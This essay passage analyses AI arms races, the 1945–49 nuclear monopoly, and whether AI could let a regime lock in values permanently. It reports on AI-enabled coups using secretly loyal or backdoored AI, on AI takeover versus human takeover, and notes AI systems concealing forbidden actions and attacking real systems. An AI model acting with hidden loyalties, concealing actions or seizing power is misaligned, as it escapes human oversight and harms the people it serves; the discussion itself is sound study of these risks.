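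Other writers answer that people can't predict what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent, just as gorillas can't predict how humans might defeat them. That is a reason to be unsure about Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough exists. If he is right, every attempt to end the acute risk period through military dominance would stop at a partial lead. Governments would still have a motive to attack first unless they also believed him.

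*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, discusses what America could do with a lead of this kind. America was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to impose its will on them. To succeed against China with tolerable losses, it would need a much greater advantage than it had in those wars. It could use its better AI to hack Chinese projects, but that would take more than clever software. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, took years to prepare, and China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran had.

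According to Mateusz, advocates of racing rarely explain how the leader would make its lead permanent. If the leader is unwilling to attack, its rivals can keep working until they catch up. This objection is weaker against Amodei, who has a plan for using a temporary lead. But his plan works only if the countries that hold out expect to stay behind for a long time, since a country that expects to catch up in two years has little reason to accept his terms.

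### The nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it failed to keep its monopoly. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

America first tried to turn its lead into a permanent agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto. America would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working.

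The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while America still had the bomb. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban the weapons and destroy the existing ones, and only then work out the controls. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. Each side wanted the other to disarm or submit to inspection first, because neither trusted what the other would do afterwards.

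Some people thought America should use force while it could. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Historians still argue about how far he wanted to go, since much of his writing was about threatening war to make Moscow accept international control. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured a preventive attack.

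The monopoly was less useful than these proposals suggest. America had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. The monopoly also didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. In April 1950, American planners considered preventive war in a policy paper, NSC-68, and rejected it. They thought an attack would be morally repugnant to many Americans, and that bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender.

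By then the monopoly was over. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. The bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki, partly because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on its design. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the secrecy of the Manhattan Project had not prevented such leaks.

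This history is somewhat reassuring for those who favor the gamble. An incomplete nuclear monopoly gave way to parity without a world war, and America passed up the chance to attack. Mateusz adds that America also refrained from striking Moscow in the 1950s and North Korea in the early 2000s, and takes this as evidence that it would not strike China either. But a few cases can't show that restraint is the rule. The governments involved had also decided that they could tolerate a rival's bomb, and governments might find it harder to tolerate a rival's superintelligence.

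Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can speed up research on its own successors, so a small lead might grow. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year. A bomb also has no goals, so the Americans of 1946 didn't have to worry that their own weapons would turn against them.

The biggest difference is that the country behind can now attack too. In 1946 the United States could strike the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had no good way to reach the laboratories and factories where America made its bombs. China today has nuclear missiles and skilled hackers, and American data centres are easy to find. The peaceful end of the nuclear monopoly is therefore better evidence about whether the country ahead will strike than about whether a frightened rival will.

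### The American lead in 2026

America has a very large lead over China in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated its electrical capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then calculated how many of Huawei's chips it could hold. The total was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, a standard AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

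Chip production shows a similar gap, and it is a broader measure of the two countries than a comparison of two sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, find that Huawei makes fewer and less powerful chips than Nvidia, leaving it with roughly 1/25 as much total computing power to sell. They think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Smuggling might not narrow the gap much. Epoch AI's full report estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times the fast memory for AI chips that China could supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

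The knowledge built into American models is much harder to keep within the country. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called *distillation*, to gain some of its abilities without repeating all the work. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. Distillation could weaken the American restrictions on selling chips to China. It is not illegal, and developers elsewhere also use it.

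An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the other direction, Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese models that anyone can download.

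None of these documents shows how much of the gap distillation closes. Developers who train a model on another model's answers may copy that model's strengths without getting ahead, and they still need chips to run their own. If AI begins to do most AI research, the side with much more computing power can run many more automated researchers. Delaney therefore warns that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models.

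It is also unclear whether China is trying to win the kind of race Aschenbrenner describes. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign in its public words or actions that it is trying to beat America to superintelligence. They also note that America has repeatedly loosened its chip restrictions, which would be odd if it were fully committed to racing. They worry that Americans could start a race by insisting that one is already under way.

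For now, the leaks may make an attack less likely. Delaney argues that a country that expects to follow closely behind has less reason to sabotage the leader, because it doesn't expect to be overpowered. In the calculation at the start of this section, China waits as long as it puts the chance of domination below 40 per cent, and access to American models helps keep its estimate low. But this access also makes it harder for America to gain the lasting lead that Amodei's bargain and Aschenbrenner's safety pause both require. If America stopped the leaks while keeping its advantage in chips, it would come closer to a decisive lead, and China would have more reason to attack before America gained it.

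## Could a flawed regime last indefinitely?

Suppose a country avoids war during the race and keeps control of its AI, but a small group inside it then uses the AI to take power. Dictatorships have fallen before, so the group's rule might be only a long delay. In the running example, bad lock-in is worth 0.1 because it never ends. If the regime collapsed after fifty years and left people about as well placed as after a failed attempt, it would be worth closer to 0.5, and the break-even risk would rise from 10 to 20 per cent. The case against the gamble therefore depends partly on how long such a regime could last.

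### Ruling without helpers

Rulers have always needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey orders, officials have to collect taxes, and workers have to keep power stations running. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally could staff the army and civil service with AI systems that obeyed him personally. An engineer could secretly train an AI to be loyal to him, and the army might later buy it without detecting that loyalty. If that AI helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people at a leading project might keep its best systems to themselves and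 use them to plan a takeover, hack their opponents and design weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

A group that seizes power this way still has to keep it, and its members will age, quarrel and make mistakes like earlier rulers.

### Keeping a goal for a million years

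Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI would let a regime keep almost any chosen values in force for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about how likely this is than about whether it would be feasible. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The last part of their argument also assumes a regime that begins with overwhelming military and economic power.

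The regime needs a detailed record of its goals. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a copy of a human brain running as software, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the regime's founders.

Digital records can last as long as someone maintains enough copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage before the next repair. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged is about one in 3,400. It falls to about one in 100,000 with five copies and one in 3 million with seven. If the regime spreads the copies around the world, no single fire or earthquake can destroy them all.

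The regime must then get AI to follow the record. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but a well-designed AI might have no goal except the regime's. The regime could test it in thousands of simulated emergencies and inspect its internal workings. Finnveden and his co-authors don't think anyone knows how to build such an AI yet. They expect the problem to be easier for a dominant regime than for a company in a race, because the regime doesn't need superhuman AI and can ban competing systems. It can therefore use slow, expensive methods.

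An AI that works in the world also has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. Those goals may be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values are, so engineers may not be able to store them in a separate file and protect only that. The regime would therefore keep the original mind in storage and start a fresh copy for each important decision. That copy would have had no time to drift, and would learn only what it needed to judge the case. The regime could also present the arguments to several copies in different orders, to check that the order didn't affect their judgment.

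The regime would regularly reset its working AIs to a state it had already tested. For jobs that need long experience, AIs with less exposure would supervise the ones doing the work. If an argument kept unsettling the AIs, the regime could keep them away from it. It could ban philosophy, or halt technological progress so that new situations rarely arose. Even an incoherent set of values could last if nobody was allowed to examine it.

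Finally, the regime has to survive disasters and enemies. Volcanoes and asteroids threaten humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power. Against human enemies, the regime could in principle assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power comparable to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year per person. The regime might need far less surveillance than this, perhaps only enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for space without permission.

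Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and disruption are solid, but they are less sure that AI can be made to keep its goals. They are especially confident that a stagnant civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Their main uncertainty about enemies is hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world.

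A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of collapse below one in 1.4 million. History offers no example of such stability, so the argument depends on whether the things that ended earlier regimes would stop happening.

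### What has ended regimes so far

*AGI and Lock-in* examines four past causes of change.

| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government, or one power that nobody can challenge |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI rulers |
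| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A lead too large for any invention to overturn, or the end of major inventions |
| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | AI forces that stay loyal and vastly outnumber the rebels |

Foreign countries can change a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime that ruled only one country would have to keep out foreign influence as well as foreign armies.

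Evidence is mixed on how much abolishing ageing would help a regime last. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and a ruler who didn't age would stay in power little longer unless AI also protected him from coups and invasions.

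The philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adds further mechanisms, including rulers designing their subjects. Most new minds would probably be AIs, whose makers could choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who designed his subjects to love him would not need to spy on them. A democracy could also lock in its values this way, if each generation made sure the next agreed with it. MacAskill worries that this would end moral progress if such progress depends on older generations dying and newer ones thinking differently, as the physicist Max Planck suggested scientific progress does.

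People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to all evidence. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher combined with a wish never to lose that wish. A ruler could even fill the government with copies of himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s, with a copy in every Politburo seat and every police and army post.

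Some of these mechanisms don't require anyone to rule the whole world. Two countries could sign a treaty and build their armies from AI systems that enforce it on both. If distant star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them for ever. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The division of space could therefore be settled soon after AI sets off an industrial boom, in favour of whoever is powerful then.

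### Ten years, then twenty

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can secure their power for only ten years, but use that decade to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for this process, in which each period of security lasts long enough to prepare a longer one.

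If each period is twice as long as the last and a regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each, its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is only 35 per cent, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the chance of losing power also halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. To have a good chance of that, rulers must therefore get better at staying in power faster than the periods lengthen.

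A partial monopoly could become permanent without anyone planning it. For example, the countries that make most of the world's AI chips might form an alliance and give it emergency powers for ten years to inspect data centres and shut down dangerous projects. The alliance would build a worldwide monitoring network and replace many of its soldiers with AI. When the ten years ended, dangerous AI would still be possible, the network would already be there, and the officials running it would warn against switching it off, so each renewal would look like a sensible precaution. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many of the resources needed for stability are spent at the start, so extending it later may take few more.

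The rulers' control can also widen over time. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that a group might at first secure only its hold on power, and start to make particular laws or values permanent later. He thinks the point of no return could therefore come well before the technology for permanent rule exists. In the running example, partial exits and failures have a combined chance of 30 per cent. If 10 of those 30 percentage points later turned into bad lock-in, the break-even risk would fall from 10 to about 5 per cent.

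A reader of MacAskill's post pointed out that the story depends on the rulers keeping the same motives throughout. That is plausible for a dictator, but an alliance of democracies would change leaders many times in forty years, and some of them might campaign to give the powers back. Elections would interrupt the process as long as the AI forces obeyed the winners.

Rulers would also have new reasons to hold on to power. Medicine that let them live for centuries would make power worth more to them. If AI produced new weapons and ideologies very quickly, leaders might face more upheaval in a year than their predecessors faced in decades, and might need unusual stability to live out a normal lifespan. Many past rulers tried to entrench their beliefs with much weaker tools. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about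 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. For example, if the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, an event that shifted those odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction, would remove a third of the variance. He gives the figure as his own view, without deriving it from a model. It covers both good and bad outcomes, so it can't be used as an estimate of b, the chance of bad lock-in.

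### Would the effects wash out?

Many people expect the effects of what we do now, except for extinction, to fade over very long periods. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not after it has set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a 2022 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, calls three parts of this view contentious: that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that early flexibility gives way to rigidity.

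History can't settle the last point, because no earlier society had the technology that is supposed to cause the rigidity. MacAskill gives the example of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Past upheaval is therefore weak evidence that upheaval will go on for ever. There is also a statistical reason to expect some kind of stability eventually. If the world has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state, good or bad, that it can't leave, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years.

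MacAskill also doubts that extinction is a special case. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at around 50 per cent. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation occupies our part of space, and someone who thought all civilisations equally good might value preventing it about 75 per cent less. An AI that overthrew humanity would probably build a civilisation too, so anyone who thinks its rule would be worse in the long run already believes that an event this century can have lasting effects on how good the future is.

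### Would rivals bring it down?

Competition between societies is harder to remove than death or revolt. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names his treatment of lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of that argument. He thinks technology could probably eliminate ageing, generational change, natural disasters and the disorder that limits a government's control. But governments with advanced technology could still attack each other, and he doesn't see why progress would end that.

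The economist Robin Hanson pressed this objection on his blog. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of *What We Owe the Future*, he also criticised the idea, although he agreed with most of the book. As Karnofsky describes the objection, competition would fill the world with beings who spend almost their whole lives working, because only the most productive would survive. Competition could therefore prevent a permanent dictatorship and still leave people with a bleak future they couldn't change.

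Karnofsky gives three ways rivalry could end. The first country with AI that automates research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers might divide the galaxy and agree never to attack each other. Or space settlements might be too easy to defend for attacks to be worthwhile. He leaves open whether any will happen. If Fearon's doubts about defeating a nuclear deterrent are right, the first is less likely than it looks, but the other two don't require anyone to win.

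Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in, and that most of his case for the century's importance would survive without it. Even if nothing became permanent, this century could still be the last chance to shape the move from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. Removing lock-in would matter more to the case for the gamble, because b would then mostly be the chance of regimes that eventually fall, and their value would depend on what they left behind.

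### Would the minds that run it change?

Even a regime without rivals could fail if its AIs thought like people, because people change their minds when they learn things. A majority vote among many AIs removes random changes, but not changes that new information causes in all of them. The regime can ask copies that haven't seen the information, but those copies may object to a decision only because they know too little. The regime then has to decide whether the experienced AIs have learned something or gone wrong, and it may not be able to tell from the stored goal.

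Finnveden and colleagues answer that a cautious regime can avoid whatever causes the trouble, by stopping progress if necessary. They still think it more likely than not that a regime could practically eliminate internal drift. Their answer works best for a regime that already controls everything. A regime with capable rivals can't safely give up science, so drift and rivalry together are more dangerous to it than either alone.

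They also mention that all societies that reflect seriously might end up with much the same values. If so, bad values could last only where the rulers refused to reflect. Such rulers would have good reason to forbid reflection, so this would be little comfort to the people living under them.

### Can anyone make AI hold chosen values?

All of this assumes that someone can give an AI a set of values and rely on it to keep them. Developers already try to do this with written statements of values. The constitution by Askell and colleagues plays a central part in Claude's training, but it warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

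*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the plans of the Anthropic team that studies how AI models work internally. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A permanent regime, however, would need AIs that keep their values even in situations nobody imagined when they were trained.

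AI is also becoming harder to check. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Lindsey's team is working on methods that read a model's internal activity directly. The regime in *AGI and Lock-in* would rely on much more mature versions of these methods.

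There is evidence on the other side. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. But each fault already had a test that gave the agents a score to improve, and no such test can show whether an AI will still interpret a constitution correctly a thousand years from now.

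In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Reliable alignment could well arrive later than AI powerful enough to run an army. If it does, a ruler might hand power to machines that don't have the values he thinks he gave them.

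A ruler who knew his AI was unreliable would have to keep human soldiers and officials, who could still overthrow him. If he trusted the AI anyway, he would give it control of the weapons and remove the people who could stop it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody solves alignment in time, the likely result is misaligned AI ruling the world rather than a return to ordinary politics. In the formula, some of the probability of bad lock-in would move to r, the chance of catastrophe.

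Lock-in can happen by accident if an AI is capable enough to keep power but has slightly wrong goals. Suppose a government tells its AI to preserve democracy, and the AI learns to protect elections but not the right to stand in them. The difference might not matter until a ruling party began to choose all the candidates. Comparing the AI with its stored original would not reveal the fault, because the original has it too. Keeping multiple copies and repairing them carefully would preserve the mistake along with everything else.

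In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill warned that permanently locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can see yet. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution would need an AI that accepts correction only from voters. An engineer who could reliably build that AI could also build one that accepts correction only from a dictator, so progress on alignment makes accidental lock-in less likely but deliberate lock-in easier.

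## How bad would a flawed but lasting future be?

A regime that lasts forever could be cruel, dull, or pleasant for everyone living under it. The running example gives bad lock-in a value v of 0.1 on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a good secure state is 1. Thoughtful people could put v anywhere from nearly 1 to far below 0, depending on which regime they imagine and whose lives they count.

A person can find her own v by imagining bets. If she would be as happy to get the regime for certain as to toss a coin between a good secure state and catastrophe, her v is 0.5. If she would choose certain catastrophe over the regime, her v is negative. In the running example, a v below −0.25 rules out the gamble.

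### How a pleasant world could waste nearly everything

In "No Easy Eutopia", part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or in space, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this world could miss most of the value within humanity's reach.

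A future confined to one solar system might be flawed because it is too small, if a galaxy full of good lives is worth billions of times more. The people in a lasting future might own vast numbers of digital minds that have moral claims. Or they might give those minds the vote and lose control of society to them, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. They might fill the world with blissful beings who know nothing and love nobody, or pursue knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. Perhaps nobody living there would notice the mistake. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong.

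A simple model shows how one flaw can spoil an otherwise good future. The model scores a future from 0 to 1 on five separate things, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiplies the scores. If every score is random, each one averages 0.5 but the product averages only 0.03. A future needs a product of about 0.48 to be in the top 0.1 per cent, and fewer than one in fifty reaches half of that.

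The model assumes that the scores are independent, which probably makes its estimate too low. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also handle other questions well. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the average product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03.

How much a comfortable world loses also depends on whether value has a ceiling. On a *linear* view, twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Many people find this view absurd. It implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-perfect universe, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

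A *bounded* view avoids this by limiting how good things can get, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most bounded views are demanding too. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's share is too small to come near it, so each additional resource adds almost as much value as the last. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, much depends on how one combines good and bad. If one totals them separately, with no limit on how bad things can get, the good reaches its ceiling while the bad keeps growing. Misusing one part in 10²² of humanity's resources, about one star system among all those it could reach, can then spoil the result.

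The forgiving version, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, also has an odd consequence. A future in which happy galaxies exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery would be no better than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make it nearly ideal.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They also separate the value of a bet from the right to make it, since someone could think a risky future more valuable and still think it wrong to impose the risk on others. A planner who shares their view may therefore give a comfortable regime a v near 0 and still refuse to treat it like extinction.

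### Could people find a better future anyway?

People may be able to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers found them. Some readers of a draft of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to "No Easy Eutopia", thought that even a world dictator might succeed in the same way, by using superintelligent advisers to work out what makes a future good and then creating it.

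He would have to want to know the answer, get it right and act on it. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. People might also agree less as they reflect more. Two people who walk from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them won't act on them. If there are none, nothing obvious would lead different people to the same conclusions.

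Great wealth may not make rulers generous either. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, that would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion.

Forethought is more hopeful about trade between groups with different values. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the minority got every other galaxy, both would get almost everything they wanted. Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose.

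But the minority must have something to trade, and a dictatorship would probably leave it with nothing. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the right moral view, and rulers are a random sample of the population. A ruling group of ten then has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 is almost certain to. A permanent treaty among many groups could therefore have a much higher v than one man's permanent rule, even if both left people equally comfortable at first.

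In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and trade then raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and he lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after closer study.

MacAskill's percentages are fractions of the value of the best feasible future, whereas v is a fraction of the value of a good secure state, which may itself fall well short of the best. If a good secure state is worth 10 per cent of the best future and a comfortable lock-in 5 per cent, v is 0.5. If the lock-in is worth 0.1 per cent, v is 0.01. To justify a low v, a planner therefore needs a reason to think that people in a good secure state would have a much better chance of improving on it than people under the regime, and not just the claim that most futures fall short of the best. MacAskill calls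 a state from which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes *viatopia*.

### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

The formula counts an AI takeover as a catastrophe worth 0, so v is negative if a dictator would make worse use of the future than a rogue AI would. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers this plausible in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025).

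Davidson first compares ordinary humans with ordinary AIs. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AI only for being helpful, honest and kind, and they can watch it far more closely than any parent watches a child. He therefore expects a typical future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person does.

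But a typical person doesn't seize the world, and a typical AI might not either, so a takeover is evidence about whoever carried it out. Suppose nine AIs in ten have good values. If an AI with bad values is fifty times as likely to take over as one with good values, there is an 85 per cent chance after a takeover that the AI has bad values. But if AIs take over because they never learned to defer to people, whatever else they value, the chance remains 10 per cent. Davidson expects something in between, with a takeover being strong evidence that training in deference had failed but only moderate evidence that training in kindness had failed too.

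The same reasoning applies to people. If one person in a hundred is a sadist, and sadists are twenty times as likely as others to seize power, about one in six of those who seize power will be a sadist. Davidson thinks the people most likely to seize power are self-obsessed, manipulative and lacking in empathy. They may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, while an AI with strange goals would have neither motive. A human ruler might also blunder in conflicts that a very intelligent AI would handle well, though good AI advice could prevent this.

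Davidson also gives reasons why an AI takeover could be worse than a human one. A dictator whose power was secure would have less need to hurt anyone. Future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting work done, and such AIs might use the future for something nearly worthless to people. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

In the forum discussion of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that he and others had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better on average than AI takeover. He noted that Davidson had written only "might be" in the title. After considering Davidson's arguments, he still thought human takeover would be better in expectation, but with significant uncertainty.

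Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson is right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard, because the harder it is, the more likely an AI is to take over and the worse its goals are likely to be when it does. He expected developers to rely more on training that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Another commenter argued that a clever AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about them. The misbehaviour that Lindsey described in 2026 makes Davidson's starting point look weaker than it did when he wrote.

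One commenter thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to kill everyone, because most human desires involve other people, even if only as admirers or victims. As long as people exist, a bad regime might still change. A critic replied that past tyrants needed other people's help, but a ruler who could replace everyone with more amusing and obedient AIs might do so.

Another dispute was about how far a tyrant's wishes would extend. Few people care what happens in other galaxies, so the area around the dictator might be terrible and the rest of the universe quite good. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* similarly argues that people's selfish wishes mostly concern their own lives and that the universe has room for everyone. This argument holds only if the ruler lets others use the rest of the universe. A ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows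 might store every star's energy for himself.

A 2026 post, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, defends human rulers more broadly. It considers what Putin would want if he knew every relevant fact, were wiser and no longer had to fight to keep power. It argues that much of what autocrats do, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals, is necessary for staying in office, and that Putin has friends and a sense of beauty like anyone else. He might torture an enemy forever, which would be terrible, but few people would want to create trillions of copies of that enemy to torture. The post concludes that his considered wishes would probably produce a pretty good future, especially compared with an empty one.

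One commenter rated Putin controlling AGI as worse than extinction, because many people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake. They also suggested that a selfish ruler might keep only a small court, leaving no vast happy civilisation to outweigh the cruelty.

The post's case also depends on the ruler agreeing to become wiser. *David Althaus's Shortform* argues that malevolent people and fanatics would resist this. Fanatical ideologies usually forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil. So v, which depends on what the ruler actually makes permanent, can be much lower than the value of what he would want after long reflection.

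### Futures worse than catastrophe

A regime can have negative value even if it produces more happiness than suffering. MacAskill tentatively thinks suffering deserves four to ten times as much weight as an equal amount of happiness. At four times, a society that devotes a fifth of its resources to causing suffering and the rest to happiness has zero value overall. At ten times, the value falls to zero if the society devotes just one-eleventh of its resources to causing suffering.

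Because v is an average, a small chance of an appalling regime can also outweigh the more likely, milder ones. If every possible regime were worth 0.3, the break-even risk in the running example would be about 15 per cent. If one regime in twenty were worth −10 instead, v would fall to about −0.2 and the break-even risk to about 1 per cent.

Sadists and fanatics could create such a world on purpose, but it could also come about through threats. For example, someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless an animal lover gave up his share of the galaxies. Forethought warns that if people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could cancel out most of the gains from trade and might make the future worse than extinction.

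Well-meaning designers could get there too, by giving an AI goals that are nearly right. The best-studied example is a version of *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. Yudkowsky explains in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that an AI following CEV would act on what all of humanity would want if people were better informed, and only where those wishes would agree. Similarly, if a friend asks for orange juice and there is only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade because you think he would want it if he knew what was in the fridge.

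People would still disagree about some things. One version of the proposal settles these disagreements in an imaginary parliament, where each person has a delegate. The delegates bargain as if the parliament would draw one vote at random and let that vote decide everything. No draw takes place, but bargaining as if one would gives minorities some bargaining power. Without it, a majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

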